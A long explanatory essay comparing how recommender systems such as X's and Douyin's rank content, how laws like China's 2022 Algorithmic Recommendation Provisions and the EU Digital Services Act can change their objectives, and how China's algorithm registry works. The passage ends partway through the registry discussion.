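# State-Set Objectives for Recommender Systems: China's Algorithm Rules, the EU's Digital Services Act, and Whose Values Are Served

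## What a recommender system optimizes and how a law can change it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees. Recommender systems fill the main feeds of TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and X, choose the next song on streaming services and arrange the products on a shopping site's front page. Unlike search engines, they usually work without a query from the user. Platforms carry so much material that some sorting is unavoidable. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, put uploads to YouTube alone at 500 hours of video a minute.

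Every recommender has an objective, which is the quantity its engineers build it to maximize or the goal that quantity stands for. For a long time, the companies that ran these systems chose the objective alone, but governments now take part. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), in English the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the Provisions), took effect on 1 March 2022. Their stated purposes include spreading socialist core values. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the harms their systems may do to society. How such laws can change a feed, and whose values the feed then serves, depend on how the system ranks items.

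### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

Platforms assemble a feed in stages, and the social network X (formerly Twitter) has described its process in unusual detail. The first stage, candidate selection, narrows the pool with methods that need less computation, because no large model could examine every recent post afresh for every user. X's "For You" feed draws candidates from two components (X, 2026). Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches posts from all other accounts. It converts the user's history and each post into long lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by authors the user has blocked.

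Next, a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, takes in the user's record of likes, replies and shares. For each remaining post, it estimates how likely the user is to take each of a number of actions. X's description lists fifteen, from liking the post to reporting it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk through the code that X released in August 2026, puts the number at about sixty. The general word for such actions is engagement, which means measured user behaviour such as watching to the end, liking, commenting and sharing.

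Ranking then reduces all the predictions for a post to a single number, the ranking score:

**score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)**

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 5. A post that a user has a 10 percent chance of liking and a 2 percent chance of replying to scores (1 × 0.10) + (5 × 0.02) = 0.2. Actions that signal displeasure, such as blocking the author, have negative weights. The system selects the candidates with the highest scores. Only the proportions between the weights affect the ranking, since doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged.

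X's engineers write that they have removed every hand-made feature from the system and rely mainly on the transformer. This fairly describes the predictions, which the model learns from behaviour, but people set the weights, as constants in a configuration file.

The system then adjusts the summed scores. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent of its score and a third 43.75 percent, so that one busy account cannot fill the screen. Posts by strangers keep 75 percent. The system picks 50 posts to show about 35, because a final round of visibility checks will drop some. Any of these stages can decide what a user sees, and a platform usually runs several such systems. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six recommendation features on YouTube, including the homepage, autoplay and the short-video section, each a separate technical product. The DSA's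 definition covers them all, because it includes any automated system "determining the relative order or prominence of information displayed".

### What X and Douyin have published about their scores

On 13 August 2026 X released the weights that its live system was using. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, gives these among others:

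| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Following a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

X's weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act on a post, not the number of people who have already acted. Some readers divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A day later X's developers added a comment to the code to correct them. On average a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a very large weight to affect the score much. If a viewer has a 5 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.005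 percent chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.025 to the score and the possible report subtracts 0.0117.

The weights in the ranking formula of Twitter, now X, have changed over time. When Twitter first published the formula in 2023, a predicted reply carried 27 times the weight of a predicted retweet, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). By August 2026 the ratio was five to one. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code by a user called Mick, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, when a like had a weight of 0.708. Because the order of posts depends on relative weights, the penalty became milder even though the number grew, falling from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times.

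Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, set out the principles of its recommendation algorithm for the first time on a "Safety and Trust Center" website, which its president, Han Shangyou, announced on 30 March 2025. As ganhuoku.cn (2025) reports, the site describes a system that estimates the probability of user actions and combines several objectives, within platform rules that limit what it may recommend. Reviewers check every item, and they check more often and apply a stricter standard as an item draws more traffic. A later addition to the site lets visitors play through the process. Huanqiu's *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序 平台首次发布可交互的算法科普演示* describes animations of candidate retrieval, a scoring model, and an "interest clock" that shifts recommendations with the time of day, as well as a slider that adds random variation to the list. These accounts show that Douyin predicts likes and shares, but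 they don't give the weight it assigns to each.

Both users and the company influence who becomes an internet celebrity on Douyin. On its site, Douyin says that users, not the platform, pick them, since the algorithm can only estimate whether people will like or share a video and the video itself has to move them to do it. Users' behaviour does supply the probabilities, but the company decides which actions enter the score and how much each one counts, and different weights applied to the same behaviour will produce different celebrities.

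### Engagement as a stand-in for value

A platform can observe within seconds, and at almost no cost, whether someone watched a video to the end, but it cannot directly observe whether the video was good for them. Every session yields more of the viewing data that predictive models need, so platforms came to use engagement as a proxy for what users value. The two often go together, since people tend to finish videos they enjoy and reply to friends they care about.

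People's behaviour can differ from their considered preferences, because they stare at accidents and share what makes them angry. Research comparing the two bears on paternalism, the question of when a rule may protect users from their own choices. How much they differ depends partly on which action a platform measures. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the apparent absence from Twitter's 2023 formula of any prediction that a user would pause over a tweet. It argued that optimizing for pauses spreads trashy material that people cannot help looking at but would never choose to pass on. X has since added such a prediction to its score, with a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing.

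Facebook's emoji reactions are the best-known case of a badly chosen weight. In 2016 the company added the reactions, including an angry face, beside the like button. It gave each one five times the weight of a like because emojis seemed a better sign of attention. Meßmer and Degeling recount that critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content, and that users received less problematic material after Facebook reversed it. The episode shows how much a single weight, hidden from users, can affect what they see, although it was not a controlled experiment and many other variables were involved.

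*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) examines what better objectives recommender systems could optimize. A recommender has to rank items by something, and agreeing that it should not promote false news stories does not settle which true ones it should promote. The paper therefore lists values such as well-being, privacy, control and free expression, with possible indicators for each and design changes that might serve it. The values conflict with one another, as free expression does with safety, and what entertains a user tonight may do less for that user over a year than something more informative. The list draws on earlier compilations, the judgment of the contributors (several of whom worked at Meta, Google or Spotify), and a survey and workshop with about 40 members of an industry and civil-society partnership. It is a useful inventory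 of what practitioners think matters, but it does not give anyone the authority to choose among the values.

Stray and colleagues also stress that recommenders have several kinds of stakeholder: users, content creators, the platform, and people who do not use the service at all. In these terms, the weights in X's table already favour some groups over others. X moves one post at a time from accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers towards the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed, which helps new creators at the expense of established ones. Before the feed appears, another component can reorder ordinary posts so that advertisements appear only next to material that advertisers will accept. A click through to another site has a weight of 0.2, while a reply on X has a weight of 5. This ratio suits an owner who sells attention, though the comments in X's code give another reason, which is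 that rarer actions need larger weights.

In July 2026, X decided to show users more of their friends' posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a predicted reply to an original post counts for 20 instead of 5 when the two users follow each other. Most users may well want this change, but it is also a decision by the company about what the feed is for.

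Non-users fare worst under the formula. A person mocked in an outrage video, or people in a town where a rumour starts a panic, take no action on the platform for a model to predict. Their interests can enter the score only if someone adds a term for them, and this is the most obvious place for a law to intervene.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an app has four clips to show one user, and it scores each clip with a weight of 1 for finishing it and 2 for sharing it.

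| Clip | Chance of finishing | Chance of sharing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: celebrity gossip | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80 |
| B: political outrage | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 |
| C: government video about firefighters | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45 |
| D: cooking lesson | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 |

The user sees the items in the order B, A, D, C. Outrage comes first, although the user is more likely to finish the gossip, because the company has decided that a share is worth two completed views. If a share counted for less than one completed view, A would come first, even though the user's tastes would be the same.

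But no pair of positive weights on finishing and sharing can rank C, the firefighter item, first, because the user is more likely to finish A than C and also more likely to share it. Ranking C first requires adding something from outside the engagement formula.

### Six kinds of legal intervention

A law can reach into this process at different points. The table reruns the example for each.

| Intervention | Change in the example | Resulting order |
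|---|---|---|
| Duty to promote | The platform adds 0.5 to C | C, B, A, D |
| Prohibition | The platform removes B | A, D, C |
| Risk duty | The platform subtracts 0.3 from B | A, B, D, C |
| Rule on signals | Predicted answers to "was this worth your time?" replace the score | D, C, A, B |
| User option without profiling | The newest clip comes first | C, A, D, B |
| Disclosure or registration | None | B, A, D, C |

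**A duty to promote** requires the platform to give certain material more prominence than it would otherwise have. Here, adding 0.5 to the scores of approved clips raises C to 0.95 and moves it from last place to first, though the chance that this user will finish the clip is still 35 percent. The company gives up some engagement, because the top slot now holds a clip with an engagement score of 0.45 instead of one with 0.90. The change is technically simple, and X's bonus for mutual followers is an addition of the same general sort, made for the company's own reasons. It is harder to decide which clips are approved, which someone must do before the system can add the bonus. For millions of uploads a day, that means using a trained classifier or a list of favoured accounts.

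**A prohibition** works as a filter and doesn't change the score. B disappears however popular it would have been, and the gossip clip takes its place. The legislator may not have wanted gossip either, but a ban doesn't determine what replaces the banned item, as Stray and colleagues point out about false news. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X's code includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations, with the text of the relevant statute in a comment above it. The filter treats posts from accounts the user follows differently, and X makes the same distinction with spam. It screens posts from accounts the user doesn't follow with classifiers tuned to catch as much spam as possible, which also catch more innocent posts, but it shields followers from the worst of those mistakes. How much lawful material a prohibition removes therefore depends partly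 on how the platform tunes its classifier.

Under **a risk duty**, the law specifies a kind of harm and the platform chooses the remedy. The DSA takes this approach for very large platforms. The company in the example decides that outrage clips endanger public debate and takes 0.3 off B, which falls to 0.60 and second place. A penalty of 0.05 would let the company report a mitigation measure without changing the order, while a penalty above 0.45 would send B to the bottom. Or the company could leave B alone and cut the weight of every share from 2 to 0.5, which gives A 0.65, B 0.60, D 0.425 and C 0.375. This produces the same order as the 0.3 penalty, without anyone having to judge which clips are outrageous. Cutting the share weight resembles what Facebook did with its emojis. It is easier to defend as neutral between opinions, but less precise, because it also lowers the scores of harmless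 clips that people love to share.

**A rule on signals** governs what may or must go into the score. Suppose the law requires the platform to rank items by how users would answer "was this worth your time?", and the model predicts a favourable answer with a probability of 0.8 for D, 0.6 for C, 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B. The cooking lesson (D) now ranks first and the outrage clip (B) last. Of the interventions in the table, this one moves the feed furthest towards the user's own judgment, and no official has to decide which topics are good.

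One practical weakness of the rule is that only some users will answer such a question, so the platform must predict everyone else's answers from their behaviour. Stray and colleagues list feedback that does not depend on behaviour as an open problem in the field. A weaker version of the rule might only require the platform to consider survey answers alongside engagement. D would then overtake B only if the predicted answer had a weight above 0.8. With a weight of 0.2, the outrage clip would still rank first and the cooking lesson third.

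**A user option without profiling** lets people opt out of personalized ranking. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict someone's interests or behaviour, and the simplest feed without it shows the newest item first. If C was posted most recently, followed by A, D and B, the feed shows them in that order. The firefighters' post (C) is first again, but only because of when it was posted. If the user had opened the app before then, the gossip (A) would have been first. Any such feed also favours accounts that post very often, and the option changes nothing for people who never select it. Users may not notice what a control does even when they use it. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which placebo controls raised satisfaction and others in which users failed to perceive large effects from controls that worked.

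**Disclosure or registration** obliges the platform to tell users, researchers or a regulator how its system works. By itself, it leaves the order at B, A, D, C. Researchers said X's January code release did not offer the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how X works (Engadget, *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The August release went much further and included real weights. X presented it as a way for people to find out for themselves whether the platform was limiting their reach (Hutchinson, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, 2026).

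Publishing the code can also have indirect effects, because people who post on X read it too. Within days of the August release, Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, was passing on advice about how to work within the system. If replies carry a weight of 5, creators have a reason to write posts that beg for them. X seems to have run into this problem. By Mick's account, it introduced a label in November for posts that push people to reply, and according to X's own description, predicted replies to such posts do not count. Mick could not confirm that this exclusion was switched on. Disclosure may therefore lead to a series of adjustments by creators and the company, but they decide what those adjustments are.

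### The number a law leaves out

In the example, the effect of a duty to promote depends on the size of the added term, even though such a duty looks like the most direct way for a state to set an objective. C, the firefighter video, passes the cooking lesson once the term exceeds 0.05, the gossip once it exceeds 0.35, and the outrage clip only above 0.45. A platform that adds 0.1 has promoted C, but only to third place out of four. On an app that plays one full-screen video at a time, many users will close the app before they reach the third video.

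A law that set the bonus at 0.5 would not put C first for everyone, because scores differ between users. If a second user is fonder of outrage and B scores 1.30 for them, the same bonus raises C only to 0.95. The bonus's effect also depends on the other weights, which change from month to month. If the platform doubled its weights on finishing and sharing, a fixed bonus of 0.5 would have half the effect. A multiplier is less sensitive to such changes, but it also has to differ between users. Anything above 2 would be enough for the first user, while the second would need nearly 3. The only instruction that works in all these cases is a reserved slot, which shows C first to everyone whatever the scores and so replaces ranking in that part of the screen.

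Legislators seldom set any of these numbers. They name a value instead. Stray and colleagues describe how engineers get from a value to a ranking: they find an indicator for the value, then a design change that moves the indicator. A law that names a value without giving it a weight leaves both steps to someone else, initially the platform, which has strong commercial reasons to choose a small weight.

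An official may also informally ask a company for a larger weight. Such pressure is hard to document, but it does appear to influence companies. Douyin promised its transparency center in January 2025, together with nine other measures. *Douyin to launch safety & trust center to boost algorithm transparency* (Global Times, 2025) places the promise among similar pledges by large Chinese platforms during a three-month official campaign against problems with algorithms. The timing suggests that the campaign prompted the pledges. An official could ask for more firefighters in the same way, and the resulting weight would not appear in any statute.

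## What Chinese law tells recommender systems to promote

China's recommendation rules grew out of a dispute over a news app. ByteDance, the company behind Douyin and TikTok, launched Toutiao ("Headlines") in 2012, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in the country. An algorithm, not an editor, chose what each reader saw. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the algorithm existed only to match people with material that interested them, vulgar or not. He did not want the company to teach its users any values and saw no need for an editor-in-chief. That month *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, replied in an editorial that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief more than ever. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes how that exchange led to the Provisions.

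### From Toutiao to the Provisions

*People's Daily* returned to the subject in July 2017 with a commentary that China Media Project (2017) translated. It granted that algorithms save readers time and make writers think about their audience, but complained that apps guided by clicks cater to instinct and narrow what people read. In September the paper's website ran three attacks on consecutive days. Laskai recounts in *Arguing with Robots* that the first objected that Toutiao's "robot" applied a single standard, whether an item would grab attention. This criticized the system's objective, which many users liked. One told Laskai that the app's biggest appeal was keeping state media out of the feed.

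Some of the complaints were well founded. State television exposed deceptive medical advertisements on Toutiao. An employee of a different app told Sheehan that whenever monthly user numbers fell, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds and the numbers recovered. According to Meng and Dai of the *South China Morning Post*, Zhang had told investors that viewing fell steeply in internal tests whenever Toutiao served international affairs or science. Sheehan still thinks the main motive for regulation was political. Since 1949 the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for choosing to feature a story, but Toutiao had handed that choice to software that followed each reader's interests. Sheehan infers this motive largely from what state media published, because most of the drafting took place in private.

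Regulators put pressure on ByteDance well before there were any regulations on algorithms. In December 2017 Beijing's internet regulator summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app replaced its default "Society" channel with one called "New Era", after a slogan of Xi Jinping's. In April 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently shut down ByteDance's joke-sharing app. Zhang published an apology at about four in the morning on 11 April. In China Media Project's translation, Zhang regretted putting too much emphasis on technology without recognising that socialist core values must guide it. The apology also promised much of what the Provisions would later require of all providers. ByteDance would distribute more material from "authoritative media", meaning Party-controlled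 outlets, strengthen the role of the editor-in-chief and raise its number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

Xi gave the idea its official wording in a speech to the Politburo on 25 January 2019: "The use of algorithms must be managed in accordance with mainstream values". Xi (2021) said in *Accelerate Media Integration* that the purpose was to guide public opinion better, so that the Party's voice would carry further. In December 2019 the CAC issued broad rules on online content, including a few articles on recommendation. A year later the Party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms as a subject for legislation.

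The CAC published a draft of the Provisions in August 2021. In September it joined eight other bodies, including the Party's Central Propaganda Department, in issuing guiding opinions on algorithms. These opinions, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), call for more accurate and effective dissemination of "positive energy" and urge companies to disclose their optimization objectives. The final Provisions of 31 December added socialist core values to the first article, which does not mention them in DigiChina's translation of the August draft. The final version also dropped an explicit ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

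### The duty to promote

In DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy". Article 11 requires them to actively present information that fits the mainstream orientation in key positions: the first screen of the home page, hot searches, selected items, ranked lists and pop-up windows. They must also have mechanisms for staff to overrule the ranking manually and for users to make their own choices.

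Most of these positions are prominent places that many people see, and putting an approved topic on a hot-search list is much like reserving a slot. But on an app that opens straight into a personalized video, the first screen is itself a recommendation. The list of positions also ends with "etc.", and Article 6 is not limited to particular positions, so a company cannot safely assume that the rest of its feed is exempt.

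The Cyberspace Administration of China's earlier *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019) were broader and more detailed. They list thirteen kinds of position, including the home pages of shopping sites, app stores, and the words that typing software suggests. But Article 11 only "encourages" platforms to show approved content there. Article 12 then obliges any platform with personalized recommendation to build a model that meets the requirements of Article 11, which leaves it unclear whether these platforms must show approved content or are only encouraged to. Article 11 of the 2022 text resolves this by using "shall".

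### What companies may not do, and what Article 12 encourages

Chinese content law distinguishes illegal information from "harmful" information, which companies must hold back even though it is not classed as illegal. The 2019 rules count exaggerated headlines, celebrity gossip and scandal, sexual innuendo, vulgarity and improper comment on disasters as harmful, and bar all of it from the key positions. In the earlier example of four clips, the rules would have kept the celebrity gossip off the first screen whatever its score. Article 13 of the Provisions also limits the news a recommender can draw on. A platform needs a licence to carry news, and it may pass on news only from organizations within a range set by the state.

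Article 8 bears directly on the objective because it forbids models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. It also requires companies to review their models, data and results regularly, but it sets no threshold for addiction. The Diplomat, commenting on the 2021 draft, warned that an unfavorable interpretation could hurt any business built on an endless scroll, such as the video app Kuaishou.

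Under Article 10, companies may not record illegal or harmful keywords as interests in a user's profile, or use them as tags for choosing recommendations. A company therefore cannot list "scandal" as an interest, even for someone who reads mostly about scandals. The rule suits systems that describe users with words, but a model like X's can learn that a user likes scandal without storing the keyword.

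Article 14 bans fake accounts and fake likes. It also forbids companies from blocking information, over-recommending it, or manipulating rankings and hot searches to influence public opinion or evade supervision. Moving a topic up the hot-search list by hand can therefore be a duty under Article 11, if the topic serves mainstream values, or an offence under Article 14, if the company is steering opinion for its own ends.

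Article 12 encourages companies to vary what they show and to make their rules for search, ranking and display easier to understand, but it does not require either. A translation error has made the article look more political than it is. DigiChina's English version recommends "content de-weighting", which suggests pushing disfavoured posts down the ranking. The Chinese phrase is 内容去重. The character 重 can mean either "weight" or "repeat", and 去重 is the ordinary computing term for removing duplicates. AppInChina, which publishes English versions of Chinese regulations, correctly translates the phrase as "content duplication removal". The next item, 打散, means scattering similar items through the feed, much as X does when it reduces the score of a second post by the same author.

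### Protection for minors, the elderly, workers and consumers

Articles 18 to 21 protect particular groups. Companies may not push content to minors that could lead them to copy dangerous acts, or use recommendations to get them hooked. They must also make it easy for minors to find material that is good for them. Services for the elderly must consider their needs in travel, medical care and shopping, and guard against fraud. Sellers may not use a customer's habits or preferences to set unreasonably different prices.

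The Provisions cover a delivery company's route planner as well as a video feed, because the definition in Article 2 includes algorithms for generating content, personalized pushing, ranking, filtering searches and dispatching. Sheehan traces Article 20, which protects workers, to a report that the magazine *Renwu* published in September 2020. It described couriers who ran red lights to meet the delivery times set by the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me, the two dominant food-delivery companies. The report caused an outcry, and advisers involved in drafting the Provisions told Sheehan that this was why they included protection for workers.

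Here the state did want a different objective, and companies seem to have responded. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan says its system now calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. It is uncertain whether couriers are better off, and Sheehan cites anecdotal evidence that the work is still gruelling. Public anger could change what a dispatch system optimized, but the state did not allow workers to organize and demand the change themselves, and police often detained the leaders of couriers' strikes during the same years.

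### Could an engineer derive a label or a weight?

The Provisions define neither "mainstream value orientation" nor "positive energy". In *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径*, an essay on harnessing algorithms with mainstream values, Wan Xinrong (2024), a scholar of Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University, defines the first as the set of values that holds the ruling, leading position among a society's many values. Wan says that its aims come from the Party and the people, and that the socialist core values are its centre. Officially there are twelve of these: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. "Mainstream" therefore refers to the leading position of these values rather than to what most people believe, so a company could not identify them by polling its users.

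"Positive energy" is an even looser term that covers anything uplifting, but officials also use it in a political sense. In 2018 the microblogging site Weibo suspended its hot-search list for a week after official criticism. The list returned with a section of "positive energy" topics, which ranged from the Party's anti-corruption inspections to China's contribution to world economic growth, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote ‘mainstream values’*. Both terms are still in use. In November 2025, Xi told the Politburo that officials should guide platforms to willingly spread positive energy, according to *People's Daily* (2025).

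Article 5 of the 2019 rules lists seven kinds of encouraged content and is the most useful provision for an engineer programming a recommender system. Some kinds are easy to recognise. A list of official media accounts would identify many of the videos that explain Xi Jinping Thought or publicise Party policy. Others are much harder, such as content that promotes "unity and stability" or praises "truth, virtue and beauty". A video of volunteers rescuing people from a flood shows the positive spirit of the nation, but if the narrator asks why the dam failed, it may also be an improper comment on a disaster, and two careful reviewers could label it differently. The 2022 text is less helpful because, while Article 11 of the 2019 rules refers back to the seven categories, its successor mentions only information that conforms to the mainstream orientation.

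Neither set of rules specifies how much weight promoted content should get, whether as a bonus, a minimum share of the screen or a number of slots. Scholars who want more promotion do not specify an amount either. Wan asks for greater "push weight" for content with mainstream emotional appeal, along with pop-ups and pinned posts. Jiang Junming (2024), of Jiangsu University, proposes in *推荐算法影响下主流意识形态传播的挑战及应对策略* raising the weight of mainstream ideology, grading information by quality and using mainstream values as training data. Deciding what to promote is also difficult. According to *China's approach to regulating recommendation algorithms*, a commentary on the regulation, the rules need "a great deal of interpretation" and could be hard to implement.

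Article 34 gives the CAC, the ministries for industry and public security, and the market regulator joint power to interpret the rules, but from day to day the company has to guess their interpretation. The safest choice is to favour official accounts, because no regulator is likely to object to them. Vague wording can therefore produce a narrower feed than the twelve values suggest, with plenty of Party media and less content about justice or democracy, which are also on the list.

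### Penalties for breaking the rules

The Provisions attach fines to some duties and leave others to different laws.

| Duty | Articles | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Promote mainstream values and positive energy | 6, 11 | Other laws and rules apply (Article 32) |
| Avoid models that cause addiction or overspending | 8 | Warning, then a possible fine (Article 31) |
| Keep illegal and harmful keywords out of user profiles | 10 | Warning, then a possible fine (Article 31) |
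| Refrain from manipulating accounts and rankings | 14 | Warning, then a possible fine (Article 31) |
| Remove duplicates and scatter similar items | 12 | None, as the article only encourages |
| Protect minors, the elderly, workers and consumers | 18–21 | Other laws and rules apply (Article 32) |

Under Article 31, the authorities first issue a warning or public criticism and order the company to correct the violation. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). Where another law already sets a penalty, that penalty applies instead. The fine also applies to breaches of several procedural duties, including filing an algorithm with the CAC and letting users turn off personalization.

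The 2019 rules are the most obvious of the "other rules" that could apply to the duty to promote, but they do not fully specify the penalties for breaching it. They penalize a platform that puts harmful content in a key position or whose recommendation model fails to meet their requirements. Officials first summon the company, warn it and order a correction, and in serious cases they suspend updates. The 2019 rules leave any further punishment to other laws, so a company cannot look up the fine for showing too little positive energy.

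ByteDance lost three weeks of downloads in 2018, before either set of rules existed, so the small fines do not show that the duty is weak. The penalty clauses group protection from price discrimination with the promotion of mainstream values, and the penalties for both depend on other laws. The clauses therefore do not separate politics from consumer protection.

### The case for the mandate and the case against

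Chinese supporters of the mandate start from the claim that no ranking is neutral. Su Hua, a co-founder of Kuaishou, which regulators disciplined alongside Toutiao, publicly agreed, saying that algorithms have values because there are people behind them (reprinted in China Electronics News, 2022). *People's Daily* had made the same argument in 2018, writing that every line of code represents a choice and carries values. X's table of weights supports this argument, which refutes Zhang's 2016 claim that Toutiao merely matched people with their interests.

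Wan builds on this with a passage from Marx, who held that the conflicts people blame on machines come from their use by capital. A platform tunes its algorithm for profit, and users submit to it willingly because it pleases them. Wan wants socialist core values to replace the logic of capital with one that puts people first. Jiang adds that a recommender shapes users' tastes while serving them, so users have no truly free interest that a state could override. Because users see what they want to see, they miss what they ought to see. Human editors used to prevent this, and Jiang regrets that they have ceded the job to algorithms that optimize for traffic.

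This argument is serious, because if engagement is the company's objective and not what users would want on reflection, a state that replaces it may take less from users than it first appears to. But the two essays offer little evidence. Both assume without testing that people are in an "information cocoon", where they see only what they already like. Jiang's only figure, taken from another scholar, is that social media users have a 5 to 8 percent chance of coming across views opposed to their own. Even if cocoons are as common as Jiang believes, the natural remedy is more variety, and Party material is only one kind of variety. Jiang's own proposal is a system that would detect when a user's tastes have become fixed and then send that user a set amount of content they dislike.

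Jiang also acknowledges that promotion has limits. When officials see attention falling, they tend to repeat the same messages more often, and some of the public then turns against them. Toutiao's internal tests similarly gave the company reason to expect that it would lose viewers by showing them worthier material.

The main objection from outside China is that the Provisions combine user protection with political control. The Diplomat welcomed the articles on user choice, price discrimination and harm to minors, but called the promotion of mainstream values the mark of "a paternalistic and authoritarian state". Wan would dispute that description but agrees that the purpose is political, writing that harnessing algorithms should secure three kinds of power: to lead the direction in which algorithms develop, to manage recommendation services, and to shape public discourse. By contrast, *Standardized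 Algorithm Recommendations*, a legal commentary that the Cyberspace Administration of China published when the Provisions took effect, praises the union of ethics and law, the ban on addictive models and the special rules for vulnerable groups, but does not discuss the duty to promote mainstream values.

Supporters can correctly answer that the critics' own platforms also promote values, with shareholders choosing which ones, so critics cannot reasonably demand a recommender without values. But protecting couriers and children does not require putting Party media on the first screen, because Articles 18 to 21 would work just as well without Article 11.

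## China's algorithm registry: what is filed and who can read it

The Provisions require companies to promote mainstream values but do not specify how much. If companies record a figure anywhere, it is most likely in the algorithm registry, where they file information about their recommenders with the CAC. When the CAC published the first thirty entries in August 2022, the BBC and Bloomberg reported that firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance had shared details of their algorithms with Beijing for the first time. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, a newsletter article from the same week, examined the official user manual and found the details less interesting than the headlines suggested.

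### Registry, licence, audit and disclosure

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) defines an algorithm register as a database in which organizations document and disclose information about systems they have developed or deployed. The Provisions also contain three other instruments that people easily confuse with a register.

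| Instrument | What it involves | In the Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | The company places prescribed information on record | Articles 24–26 |
| Licence | An authority decides whether an activity may begin | Article 13, for online news |
| Audit | An outsider examines the system | Article 28, official security assessments |
| Public disclosure | The company explains the system to its users | Article 16 |

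A news app that has filed its algorithm still needs a news permit, and its filing number is not evidence that an official has inspected the software.

### Filing step by step

In DigiChina's translation, services "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities" must file. The Provisions define neither phrase. Pi and colleagues write that, in practice, the duty covers every AI service open to the public. A draft regulation of July 2026, which 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) summarizes, would require a security assessment of any internet service that fits the same description.

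Articles 24 to 26 set out the procedure:

1. Within ten working days of starting the service, the company submits its name, the form of service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish.
2. The CAC or its provincial office checks that the materials are complete. It has 30 working days either to issue a filing number and publish the entry, or to refuse and explain why.
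3. The company displays the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published entry.
4. It reports any change in the filed information within ten working days. If it closes the service, it has twenty working days to cancel the filing.

Article 27 separately requires these companies to carry out a security assessment under other state rules. If a company used false materials to get its filing number, the authorities cancel the filing and, in serious cases, impose the fine set out in Article 31.

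Under Article 25, officials can refuse a filing only if the paperwork is incomplete. Nothing in the filing articles lets them reject a complete filing because of what the recommender maximizes, though they can order changes after an assessment under Article 28. The deadlines also allow a service to run for up to 40 working days, about eight weeks, before it receives its filing number.

### Approval before launch

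Pi and colleagues describe a much stricter system, which they call "pre-market approval", and write that deploying an algorithm without a filing number is illegal. Following official directives, some app stores have removed apps that did not comply and now ask for a filing number before listing new ones. Article 24's ten-day grace period is therefore of little use to a company that cannot get its app listed without a number.

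But "approval" fits chatbots better than feeds. Pi and colleagues call the review of an ordinary algorithm filing a "procedural check" through the online system. Only large generative models go through testing and repeated consultations with local officials. The app stores have made new video apps file before launch, but officials still seem to check only whether the form is complete. Established platforms face even less pressure. Douyin was in the stores years before the registry existed, and it reports changes to its recommender afterwards, if it has to report them at all. Pi and colleagues worked from published documents and could not observe the checks, so it is hard to know how closely officials read the forms.

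### What the regulator receives

On the form, the company must first provide its business licence, its number of monthly users, and identity papers for its legal representative and for the employee responsible for the algorithm. It must also describe how users reach each of the product's algorithmic functions, how they can control personalization, and how the service protects minors.

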